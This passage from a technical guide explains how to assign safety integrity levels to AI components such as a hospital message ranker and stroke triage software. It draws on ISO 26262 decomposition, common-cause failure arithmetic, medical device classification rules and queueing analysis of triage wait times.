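The number of tests matters too. If clinicians catch all of 30 planted errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1 in 10. To support a claim of 1 in 100, they would have to catch all of about 300. Three misses in 60 suggest a miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%, and INERIS would give no credit for that. These figures assume that the tests are independent, so 300 tests on one unusually careful clinician would prove little about the rest of the staff.

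Planting errors too often can also distort the result. For some doctors in Pakistan, half the recommendations were wrong, and a reviewer who sees that many errors has good reason to be suspicious. In a hospital where 1 dose in 1,000 is wrong, clinicians may go weeks without seeing an error. The tester should keep planted errors rare and spread them over months. Frequent tests might still be worthwhile because they keep people alert, but then the measured rate holds only while the tests continue.

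Somebody also has to collect the results. GAO found the TSA's data on projected images too incomplete to describe national trends, because the agency could not provide scores for every airport. A hospital with results from only its best-run wards would have the same problem.

### Reviewers cannot correct what they never see

All of this assumes that the wrong output reaches a reviewer, but a ranker's worst errors don't. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the AI did not prompt them. The hospital's nurses can correct the ranker when it puts a trivial message too high, but not when it puts an emergency below the cut-off.

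Suppose that in a month the ranker puts 60 trivial messages near the top and 40 emergencies below the cut-off. The nurses recognise 57 of the 60 messages as trivial, so a review of the messages they read gives a catch rate of 95%. But they catch none of the errors that could kill someone, because they never read the messages below the cut-off. Giving the nurses more time for each message would raise the 95% without helping them find those emergencies, and could leave more emergencies unread by moving the cut-off up.

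The same gap can persist in a large government programme. The TSA's Secure Flight system compares airline passengers with watch lists, and GAO found that the agency had no measure of how many true matches the system missed. Staff who examined only flagged passengers could have found false matches but could not have counted missed ones.

The hospital can estimate how many emergencies the ranker leaves out by having a nurse read a random sample of the messages below the cut-off over many shifts. If the nurse reads 10 of the 50 unread messages in each shift and finds 6 emergencies in 30 shifts, the ranker is leaving out about one emergency per shift. The hospital can also send in messages from fictional patients with dangerous symptoms and see whether a nurse responds in time. The TSA's "red team" exercises are similar. GAO describes them as tests of the whole screening system, whereas the projected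 images test only the screener.

Sampling can show how often the ranker misses emergencies, but it catches few of them. To find nine in ten, the nurse would have to read 45 of the 50 messages, and the hospital would save almost no time from the cut-off. A separate program that scans the unread messages for urgent symptoms would take less of the nurse's time, but it should count towards a lower rating only if it could recognise the vaguely worded emergencies that the ranker had put too low.

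## Pass the level down to the component

Human review can justify a lower level for a component, but engineers more often justify it with another piece of technology. In the car industry, a part starts with the full level of the requirement it serves. Its developers can lower that level only by showing that the part could not cause the harm, or that an independent part would prevent it.

### Inheritance

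Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its safety goal. Under Part 9 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the hardware or software that implements the requirement inherits that ASIL too. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest of their ASILs, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains.

*Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition* (Favaro and Piovesan, 2011) works through a function that reads several sensors and switches on an electric motor. Switching the motor on at the wrong moment is an ASIL D hazard. A fault in any one sensor could cause this, so every sensor starts at ASIL D, along with the processor, the motor and the circuit that drives it.

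They then look for parts that could not cause the harm. This type of motor turns only if it receives three precisely timed signals, which a broken driver circuit could not produce by accident. The circuit, its command line and the motor therefore drop to QM. With a different type of motor, they would have stayed at D.

If the hospital built its four components on one language model, that model would take the level of the most demanding component, even when it was only sorting a list. It would also be hard to exempt the model the way Favaro and Piovesan exempt the driver circuit, because a language model can produce almost any text. The hospital could rule out some errors by having ordinary software accept only the names of the four queues, but the model could still name the wrong queue.

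### Splitting a requirement between two parts

In ASIL decomposition, engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones and give them to independent parts. Each part must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. The standard allows these splits:

| Original level | Allowed splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

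If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels in each split add up to the original level. Engineers write the original level in brackets, so B(D) means a level B requirement that came from a level D goal.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) gives three reasons to split a requirement: a part may be too complex to meet a high level, meeting it may cost too much, or the part's developers may not have followed ISO 26262. All three can apply to a neural network.

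D + QM looks like the most attractive split for AI because the AI part needs only ordinary quality management, but the other part must meet all of level D. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component in an ASIL D function with a simpler monitor that engineers verify to, say, ASIL B. The table then requires the AI component to meet B as well. If the AI component can't meet any ASIL, the monitor has to meet D.

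Splitting does not change the targets for random hardware failures, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the current edition, keeps independent reviews and audits at the level of the original goal.

Adding a safety device does not lower any level by itself. Favaro and Piovesan add an interlock that blocks their motor above a certain speed, but at first every part that was at D stays there. They then consider four ways to split the requirement:

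- The interlock (D) and the ordinary software (QM) share a processor. Engineers would have to show that no fault in the shared operating system, memory or arithmetic unit could defeat the interlock, and Favaro and Piovesan find too many problems with this.
- A separate chip runs the interlock (D), and the processor drops to QM. The chip costs about a tenth as much as a processor and has its own clock and power supply.
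- Two processors each meet B. This needs twice the hardware and two differently designed programs, which they call prohibitively expensive.
- The processor meets C and the interlock meets A. A project might choose this if it has to reuse an old, simple interlock.

The C + A split goes against ISO's advice, which is to give the safety mechanism the higher level because it is usually smaller and simpler. The separate chip is cheap because the safe action, keeping the motor off above a certain speed, is so simple.

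### Interference and independence

Two parts have freedom from interference if no failure in one can make the other fail in a way that breaks a safety requirement. Engineers call a failure that spreads this way a cascading failure. Independence also excludes common-cause failures, in which one event directly causes both parts to fail. The consultancy exida explains the difference in *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*.

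Engineers can split a requirement between parts only if those parts are fully independent. When a QM part merely shares a computer with a part that has an ASIL, they only need to show freedom from interference. If they can't, the QM part must meet that ASIL too.

Suppose the hospital runs its ranker on the same server as a program that scans low-ranked messages for urgent symptoms. If the ranker crashes the server, the scanner stops too, which is interference. If both programs misjudge a chest pain message because it is vaguely worded, their failures share a cause even though neither program affected the other. Moving the scanner to its own server would prevent only the first kind of failure.

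The definition of interference may be incomplete. In *A question about ISO26262*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Haworth (2017) points out that one part can make another fail while performing its own function correctly. For example, the ranker could sort a long queue correctly but use so much of the server's processing time that the scanner falls an hour behind. An assessor who looked only for the effects of the ranker's failures would miss this.

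### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose either of two channels is enough to prevent an accident, and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000 demands.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats both. Such a cause arises once in 1,000 demands, and chance coincidences among the remaining failures add a little more:

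P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is each channel's failure rate and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause. With p at 1 in 100, the formula gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |

On the low-demand scale, a 10% share is enough to take the pair from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

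Channels can also fail together because some cases are hard for both. Suppose one in ten of the hospital's urgent messages is vague. The router and a separate scanner each miss 9% of the vague messages and 0.1% of the clear ones, so each misses about 1 in 100 overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they both miss about 1 urgent message in 1,200. Multiplying the two overall rates would give 1 in 10,000.

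### Why AI models fail together

AI models can share causes of failure in many ways. Models that learn from the same **training data** can have the same gaps, such as too few messages from elderly patients. Products from two vendors may use the same **base model**. A shared **sensor or input** can mislead both channels, as when two dose calculators use the same wrong weight. A shared **prompt** can also mislead both, as when two language models receive the claim that chest tightness is usually muscular.

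Comparing two channels doesn't reveal an error that both make. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and reports a fault if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both drift in the same direction, the difference stays small and the system reports no fault. Similarly, two models that share a base model may agree because they have made the same mistake.

ISO says that duplicating a part is generally not enough to lower its ASIL. Engineers have to show that the copies are sufficiently independent, or that anything that makes both fail leaves the car in a safe state. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) extends this analysis from faults to the limitations of sensors and perception software.

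Egawa and Mariani list ways to make AI channels more diverse. Different teams can build them, using different labelling rules, training data and formulations of the problem. The channels can also use different sensors, hardware, self-checks and types of AI. The checklist is useful, but it describes how developers built the channels and does not measure how often they fail together. Two teams with separate training data might both have too few examples of vague messages, so both channels could fail on them.

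The hospital can get better evidence by running both channels on the same cases and counting how many of the router's misses the scanner also misses. If the router misses 100 of 10,000 urgent messages, an independent scanner with a 1% miss rate should miss about one of those 100. If the scanner misses 11, about a tenth of the router's failures have a common cause, and the hospital should use 11% as the scanner's miss rate when calculating how well the scanner backs up the router.

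The result also depends on which cases are in the test. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide a component's operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and estimate its reliability in each. They tried this on an object detector for road scenes and found situations where it performed poorly, as well as gaps in the data. A single overall failure rate had hidden both. They suggest collecting the evidence in shadow mode, in which the component runs on live data but nothing acts on its output. The hospital could run a scanner this way for several months before relying on it.

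### Limiters, back-ups and votes

Engineers use three main arrangements to justify a lower level for an AI part. A conventional limiter can restrict what it does, a conventional back-up can take over from it, or several models can vote. Egawa and Mariani present voting as the choice when engineers have neither known safe limits nor a conventional back-up.

A **limiter**, or supervisor, keeps the AI's output within a range that engineers know to be safe. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies one to a model that estimates a battery's charge, and warns that the limiter must be able to intervene for every type of failure the model can have. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the model. The hospital's dose limit doesn't catch wrong doses that are plausible, so the calculator would still need its own requirement for those.

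A limiter also needs reliable information. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, finds that traditional monitors check a system's decisions but often rely on its perception without checking it. A limiter that kept a car two metres from every detected pedestrian would not protect a pedestrian the model failed to detect. The ranker has no safe range for a limiter to enforce, because any order of the messages is a valid list.

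A **back-up** is a simpler system that takes over when the AI misbehaves. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the learned parts and the safety-critical parts run in separate domains on one computer. A safety monitor switches the system to a simpler, safer controller if it detects a potentially unsafe state.

This arrangement requires a back-up that is safe enough, a way to detect that the AI has gone wrong, and enough time to switch. ISO generally does not allow engineers to lower the level of the switch itself. Detection is often the hardest part because, as the survey notes, a neural network can give a wrong output with a high confidence score. The hospital's nurses can return to the order of arrival if the ranker crashes, but they get no warning when it ranks an emergency too low.

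Switching the AI off may not be safe either. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* observes that the standard mostly assumes that switching a system off is safe, but an automated vehicle has to keep working after a fault. For systems that must keep working, the standard requires engineers to show that the remaining parts will be available. The hospital's router also needs a back-up, because new messages reach nobody when the router is off.

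A **vote** requires models that fail on different cases, a voter that meets the original level, and a rule for disagreements. Suppose three router models each miss 1% of urgent messages and wrongly mark 5% of the others as urgent. The last column assumes these false alarms are independent.

| Rule for marking a message urgent | Urgent messages missed, if failures are independent | Missed, if a tenth have a cause common to all three | Other messages marked urgent |
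|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| At least two of three agree | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 | 0.7% |
| Any one of three is enough | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 14% |

If the models were independent, letting any one of them raise the alarm would be by far the safest rule. With common causes of failure, this rule is only slightly safer than a majority vote and produces about 20 times as many false alarms, which would lengthen the urgent queue.

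An assessor should also ask which failures a monitor addresses. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that separate research communities developed the existing methods and that each method covers only some of the risks. For instance, a monitor that detects unusual images may miss a wrong answer on an ordinary image.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 derives requirements for an AI element

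After a model inherits an ASIL, developers still have to determine how accurate it must be. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers this step. It supplements ISO 26262 and addresses inadequate AI outputs as well as faults. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for BSI, applies it to a model that detects stop signs from a car's camera. The derivation goes from the road to the training data:

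1. A safety analysis of the vehicle sets how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing by the number of signs it will meet gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them.
2. The car sees each sign in many video frames. Engineers work out how many detections it needs, and how far away, to stop without braking hard.
3. This leads to three requirements. The model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely report a sign that isn't there.
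4. Developers combine these into one score that they can measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The model must achieve it across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage to the sign and objects in front of it.
5. The data must cover every viable combination of these conditions. The developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, remove signs that Britain does not use, and add synthetic rain because the originals contain too little heavy rain.
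6. People who did not develop the model build a separate set of images to test it.

In the example, the chosen model scores above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on the test's scale. If a model performed too poorly in fog, its developers could collect more data, change the design or ask for the vehicle to operate only in thinner fog. The engineers responsible for the whole car would have to deal with that last request.

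The steps are clear, but some are only weakly supported by the ones before them. Hawkins does not give the permitted number of missed signs, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. Two models can also both detect 95% of frames but differ in safety. A model that misses one frame in 20 of every sign is probably safe, but if a model misses every frame of one sign in 20, the car would drive through that sign. Developers should therefore also measure the share of signs that the model misses in every frame.

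The single score needs a similar check. It combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, so a model that does poorly on one could make up for it on another. Hawkins accepts that developers have to justify the 0.90 threshold against all three requirements.

### From a safety target to an error rate per image

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the numbers for a similar problem, an emergency brake for taxiing aircraft. A neural network detects "No Entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera. Pai considers only the alert to the crew. Because the pilots are the main safeguard, failure of the alert counts as minor and the target is fairly lenient.

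An earlier safety assessment allows the network to cause 4 missed alerts in 10,000 flights. An aircraft encounters two such signs per flight on average, and Pai uses a target of 2 missed alerts in 10,000 taxi operations.

The network has time to examine 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, then:

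P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

The result equals the target when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives about 0.5 missed signs in 10,000. So a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough for a system that is allowed to miss only one sign in 5,000.

Developers also have to measure p precisely enough. Pai allows an error of 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and accepts a probability of 0.001 that the measurement is further off than that:

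n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393

The test therefore needs 26,393 independent images that represent real conditions.

The weak point is again the assumption of independence, which Pai acknowledges does not hold for successive images of one sign, since dirt on the lens or low sun can affect all 12. If the network either detected a sign in all 12 images or missed it in all 12, a miss rate of 0.1 per image would mean missing one sign in ten, 500 times the target. Even if only 1% of the misses came from causes that affected all 12 images, the system would miss about 1 sign in 1,000, five times the target.

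Pai replies that the calculation only sets the requirements, and that developers must verify them with realistic, dependent images. This is reasonable if they test the requirement for whole signs, not just the one for single images. They would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign to be 95% confident of meeting the target. A test on 26,393 unrelated photographs could not replace this, because it would not show how often the network misses the same sign repeatedly.

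Pai also leaves out false alarms and calls the current requirements too optimistic. Still, developers can trace the derived figure to a safety target, which they cannot do with a general benchmark score.

### A correct level and a harmful model

A component can have the correct ASIL, work exactly as designed, and still cause harm because it perceives the world poorly. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes hazards from a system's limitations and from foreseeable misuse.

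*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. A perception model checks whether the car is on a suitable road. If the car is on a similar road beside a motorway, the model may mistake that road for the motorway. The car may then offer the feature, and a driver who accepts could end up in a collision.

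They rate the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM. They also consider the driver responsible for using the feature only where it is safe. ISO 21448, by contrast, requires a closer look at the remaining risk of this hazard because the harm could be more than trivial and the driver might not be able to prevent it. The driver may not know which roads are suitable for the feature, and the car has just indicated that this one is.

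The example shows how a QM rating can miss a hazard, but not how often this happens. Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the remaining risk is too high and do not measure it.

They then derive requirements for the model, including that it:

- combines GPS, camera and radar data
- classifies at least 99% of situations correctly
- makes no more than one false classification in ten hours
- triggers an alert and slows the car if its confidence falls below 0.80.

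One of the two accuracy requirements is much stricter than the other. A model that checks the road five times a second makes 180,000 checks in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 false classifications, while the other requirement allows only one. The confidence threshold may also miss errors, because a model that mistakes a side road for a motorway may assign high confidence to the error. Abbaspour and colleagues propose testing the finished system against a limit such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements if it fails. This test would count harm from a model that works as built, which the QM rating leaves out.

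## Apply the medical device software classes

A company that makes medical software has to use two scales, whereas a carmaker passes one level, the ASIL, from a hazard down to a part. The class of the device determines how closely regulators examine the product, and the safety class of the software determines how much design and testing the developers must do. One product can rate high on the first scale and low on the second, mostly because safeguards outside the software can lower its safety class, while no safeguards affect the device class.

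### The matrix for device class

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. In IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), they cover software that has a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. They sort it into four categories, of which IV has the greatest impact on patients:

| Patient's condition | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives care | Information informs care |
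|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Information is used to treat or diagnose if it leads to action immediately or soon. It is used to drive care if it guides the next test or treatment, and IMDRF includes triage in this category. It is used to inform care if it will not trigger action in the near term.

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. Treatment for a serious condition is normally less urgent, so the user has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without support from specialists.

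A component that only sorts patients by urgency is therefore in category III if some of them may be critically ill, one step below software that diagnoses them. A lesser role can lower the category by at most two steps, so software for critical conditions never falls below category II.

A software module keeps its own category inside a larger system, whereas a car part starts with the level of the requirement it serves. Software with several uses gets the highest category that any one of those uses would get.

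The category depends on the manufacturer's stated use, which may differ from how clinicians use the tool. If a tool is meant to inform doctors but they come to treat its output as a diagnosis, it stays in the lower category until the manufacturer changes the stated use.

The category can be debatable even when the statement is clear. IMDRF puts an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes in category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition. But many of its users are lay people, and under IMDRF's rule the app belongs in category III if they use it without a specialist's support.

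### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has four classes, from I (lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. Rule 11 assigns software to them:

- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It moves up to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious decline in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or an irreversible decline.
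- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves. For class IIa and above, they need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against the regulation.

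Read literally, the rule makes no allowance for a modest role. Suppose a program ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor. A wrong ranking could lead to a decision that kills the patient, which points to class III. But the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019) puts such a program in class IIa. The Group, which represents the EU's member states, reasons that the ranking only informs care for a critical disease. It translates IMDRF's matrix into EU classes like this:

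| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives care | Informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Six of the table's nine cells are class IIa, so the EU makes fewer distinctions than IMDRF at the low end. The table is only illustrative, the guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Rule 11 means. A manufacturer that claims IIa for a ranking tool is relying on an interpretation that a court could reject.

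The Group's reasoning is plausible for chemotherapy, because an oncologist knows the drugs, sees every option and usually has time to compare them. It would be much weaker for a list too long for anyone to read in full.

Judging the seriousness of a condition can be just as hard. IMDRF puts software that analyses heart rate to help a clinician diagnose an irregular heartbeat in category II. The Coordination Group puts an app that detects abnormal heartbeats and guides a physician's diagnosis in class IIb, which corresponds to category III. Both treat the information as driving care, so they evidently disagree about whether the condition is serious or critical.

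The classes apply only to software that counts as a medical device. The Group's test is whether the software has a medical purpose, regardless of the risk of harm. Staff-planning software is not a device, even though a mistake could leave a ward without nurses. But sorting can be a medical purpose. A late draft of the Group's 2025 revision counts a laboratory module as a device if it assesses how critical each test is and automatically reorders the tests using patient data. The Commission published the final revision in June 2025, and Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found useful clarifications in it but no substantive changes.

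### The proposal to change Rule 11

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (16 December 2025) would simplify the device rules, including Rule 11. According to RAPS, Commission official Al Khayat said the aim was to align the rule with IMDRF's matrix and avoid putting software with limited impact on patients in high classes. Al Khayat added that turning a matrix into words is very complicated.

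Lawyers disagree about how much would change. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, expects some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports the view that almost all medical software would remain in class IIa or above. COCIR, an industry association, objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation.

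COCIR has an interest in lighter rules, but its objection matters for components that rank or route. The distinction between informing and driving care now comes from non-binding guidance. If those terms enter the regulation, manufacturers and notified bodies will have to argue about their legal meaning.

The proposal was still going through the European Parliament in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Economic and Social Committee's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics/Simplification* records that the Council asked for an advisory opinion on 24 March. The existing Rule 11 applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new one and it takes effect.

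### Describing the risk before adding safeguards

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the matrix without setting any classes. It is most useful for its advice on probability. Like the US military's software safety handbook, IMDRF suggests setting the probability that the software fails to 1. The assessor then estimates the rest of the chain:

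probability of harm = 1 × chance that nobody corrects the error × chance that the uncorrected error causes harm

IMDRF also wants assessors to categorise the software before the manufacturer adds safeguards. The manufacturer therefore can't justify a low initial category by planning to add a warning screen later.

IMDRF also asks whether the software is a single point of failure. Suppose an app relieves pain through a therapeutic experience. If it fails, cancer patients who also take painkillers still have their medicine, but arthritis patients who can't take other painkillers have nothing else, so IMDRF considers the risk higher for them. Having a clinician among the users does not automatically lower the risk, because the software then has to convey its information properly to two different groups.

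IMDRF calls software "conditionally" autonomous when it decides some cases alone and passes the rest to a person. In its example, the software searches health records for adults who may have prediabetes, an early stage of diabetes, and shows clinicians only those above a threshold. A clinician reviews every patient the software flags but isn't told about the others.

IMDRF nevertheless concludes that this software is probably low-risk and not a single point of failure, because doctors could still find the condition during routine care. That seems reasonable for prediabetes, which develops slowly enough that doctors have several chances to notice it. The same design would be much more dangerous for strokes, because the next routine appointment would come too late.

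### Software safety classes under IEC 62304

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, was published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It has three safety classes. To assign a class, developers assume that the software will fail and ask what could happen next. They may take into account safeguards outside the software, such as hardware, an independent software system or a clinical procedure.

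| Class | Result of a failure, after counting outside safeguards | Main development work |
|---|---|---|
| A | No hazardous situation, or one with an acceptable risk | Planning, requirements, testing of the whole system, control of changes |
| B | Unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious | Adds architecture, checks on each unit and integration testing |
| C | Unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | Adds detailed design and stricter criteria for accepting each unit |

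Software counts as class C until the developers assign it another class. A model's accuracy can't lower the class, because the developers have already assumed that the model fails. They can lower the class only by showing that the harm would be less serious or that something outside the software would control the risk.

Suppose a hypothetical program sets how fast a pump delivers a strong painkiller. Too much could stop the patient's breathing, so the program is class C. If the manufacturer adds a mechanical limiter that keeps the pump below a dangerous rate for every patient who might use it, a failure could still deliver too little and leave the patient in pain for a while, which would probably make the program class B. The device class would stay the same because the product still treats the same patients for the same condition.

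The protective circuits of the Therac-20 are an example of an outside safeguard. A check inside the same program does not count as one, because the developers assume that the program fails, and that failure could disable the check too.

Each part of the software takes the class of the whole unless the developers document why it can have a lower one. They have to explain how they keep its failures from affecting the parts with a higher class, which is called segregation. One way is to run the two on separate processors. Segregation resembles freedom from interference in a car.

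A class C product might contain a model that reads scans, a module that sorts them and a monthly usage report. The report could be class A if it works from a copy of the data and cannot alter, slow or crash the rest of the product. The sorting module may be only a few lines of ordinary code, but it has to stay in class C because an error there could delay an urgent scan even if the model read it correctly.

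The classes are less helpful for the model itself, because the detailed design that class C requires reveals little about which scans a neural network will misread. IEC and ISO have been preparing a second edition of the standard, so developers should check which edition their regulator recognises before planning the work.

### The US boundary for decision support

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, it has to meet four conditions:

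1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from certain diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

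In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions. It had previously held that software must offer a list of options, not a single recommendation. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules on software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

The US test depends on what the software analyses and whether a professional can check its reasoning, while the EU classes depend on the possible harm. The chemotherapy program, for example, is a class IIa device under the EU guidance. In the United States, it might not be a device if it worked from written test results and showed the doctor its reasons, but it would be one if it analysed the scans themselves.

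The fourth condition requires only that the professional be able to review the basis for the software's advice, even if they never do. In experiments, doctors often accept wrong advice, so software that falls outside the US rules is not necessarily low-risk. An assessor should still rate it by the harm it could cause.

### Triage software that only reorders a list

Radiologists often read scans in order of arrival. Triage software checks each new scan for an urgent condition, such as a blocked artery in the brain, and moves suspicious scans up the list. The radiologist still reads every scan and makes every diagnosis, so the software is a good test of the claim that a component "only ranks".

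The software analyses images, so it is a medical device in the United States. The FDA authorised the first such product in 2018, for suspected strokes, and placed this type of software in class II, the middle of three US classes. Under the FDA's definition, the software may not mark a location on the image or remove a scan from the list. Stroke triage drives care for a critical condition, so it is category III on IMDRF's matrix. The EU guidance would put it in class IIb.

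*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a paper by FDA researchers, uses queueing theory to calculate how much time such software saves. In its simplest model, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan on average, and scans arrive at random. One patient in ten has the disease. The software flags 95% of these patients and, by mistake, 11% of the others. If a flagged scan arrives while the radiologist is reading an unflagged one, the radiologist switches to the flagged scan.

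Let T be the average reading time and ρ the share of the radiologist's time that the scans take up. Without the software, the average wait is:

W = ρT / (1 − ρ)

If the scans take up 80% of the radiologist's time, everyone waits 0.8 × 10 / 0.2 = 40 minutes on average.

The software flags 19.4% of all scans. Flagged scans wait only behind other flagged scans, and together they take up 0.194 × 0.8, or about 15.5%, of the radiologist's time. By the same formula, their average wait is 1.8 minutes.

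The software does not make anyone read faster, so the average over all patients remains 40 minutes. The unflagged patients have to wait longer to make up for the time that the flagged ones save:

unflagged wait = (40 − 0.194 × 1.8) / 0.806 ≈ 49 minutes

For 1,000 scans, the result is:

| Patients | Number | Average wait without the software | Average wait with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease, flagged | 95 | 40 min | 2 min |
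| Have the disease, missed | 5 | 40 min | 49 min |
| Do not have it, flagged by mistake | 99 | 40 min | 2 min |
| Do not have it, not flagged | 801 | 40 min | 49 min |

Patients with the disease wait about 4 minutes on average, a saving of 36 minutes. Thompson and colleagues write that the saving is about an hour, but one of their plots shows 36 minutes, which agrees with the formulas. If the radiologist always finished the current scan first, flagged patients would wait about 9 minutes instead of 2, so the saving would be smaller but still large.

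The software moves most of the 801 patients in the last row down the list, though some of them may have another urgent condition that it does not look for. Thompson and colleagues model only one disease and leave this problem for later work.

The effects also depend on how busy the radiologist is:

| Share of the radiologist's time taken up | Everyone, without the software | Flagged | Unflagged |
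|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 min | 1 min | 5 min |
| 80% | 40 min | 2 min | 49 min |
| 90% | 90 min | 2 min | 111 min |

Thompson and colleagues conclude that triage software is most useful in a busy, short-staffed clinic, but by the same calculation its misses do the most harm there. A missed patient waits about a minute longer than before in a quiet clinic but 21 minutes longer in the busiest one. A hospital that rated the software in a quiet month should therefore repeat the rating if it loses a radiologist.

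To find the software's IEC 62304 class, the developers have to consider worse failures than an occasional miss. If the software crashed, the radiologist would go back to working in order of arrival, and patients would wait 40 minutes as before. If a fault instead reversed its answers, the software would flag every patient without the disease and none of those with it. At 80% load, patients with the disease would then wait 169 minutes on average. That delay could permanently disable a stroke patient, so the software is class C unless something outside it would prevent the delay.

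One safeguard might be an independent program that alerts staff whenever a scan has waited an hour, however the triage software classified it. This program would limit the delay without having to recognise a stroke, so the two programs would be unlikely to fail for the same reason. It might be a better safeguard than having emergency doctors phone the radiologist about every suspected stroke, because if they did this reliably, the triage software would add little for those patients.

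The time saved should help patients, but how much is less certain. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of stroke trials in which 3.9% of patients had less disability for every 15 minutes earlier that treatment began. At that rate, saving 36 minutes would help about 9 patients in 100. This assumes that every minute saved in the reading queue brings treatment forward by a minute, but patients may have to wait for a surgical team or an operating room.

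A randomised trial found a smaller saving. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, studied 243 stroke patients at four hospitals in the Houston area. At a randomly chosen time, each hospital switched on software that detected blocked arteries and alerted clinicians' phones. With the software on, the procedure to remove the clot started about 11 minutes sooner after patients arrived. At the rate above, this would help about 3 patients in 100. The trial found no clear difference in how many patients could later live independently, but it was too small to detect an effect of that size.

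The software in the trial also let clinicians message each other, so some of the time saved may have come from better communication rather than from the detection. A trial of stroke patients also can't show whether other patients waited longer for their scans. A hospital can check this by comparing the waits of unflagged patients, including those who turn out to have a different emergency, before and after it installs the software.

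## Apply the legal tests for components that sort or score

If medical software is an AI system and needs a notified body's assessment, it is "high-risk" under the EU AI Act, however small its role.

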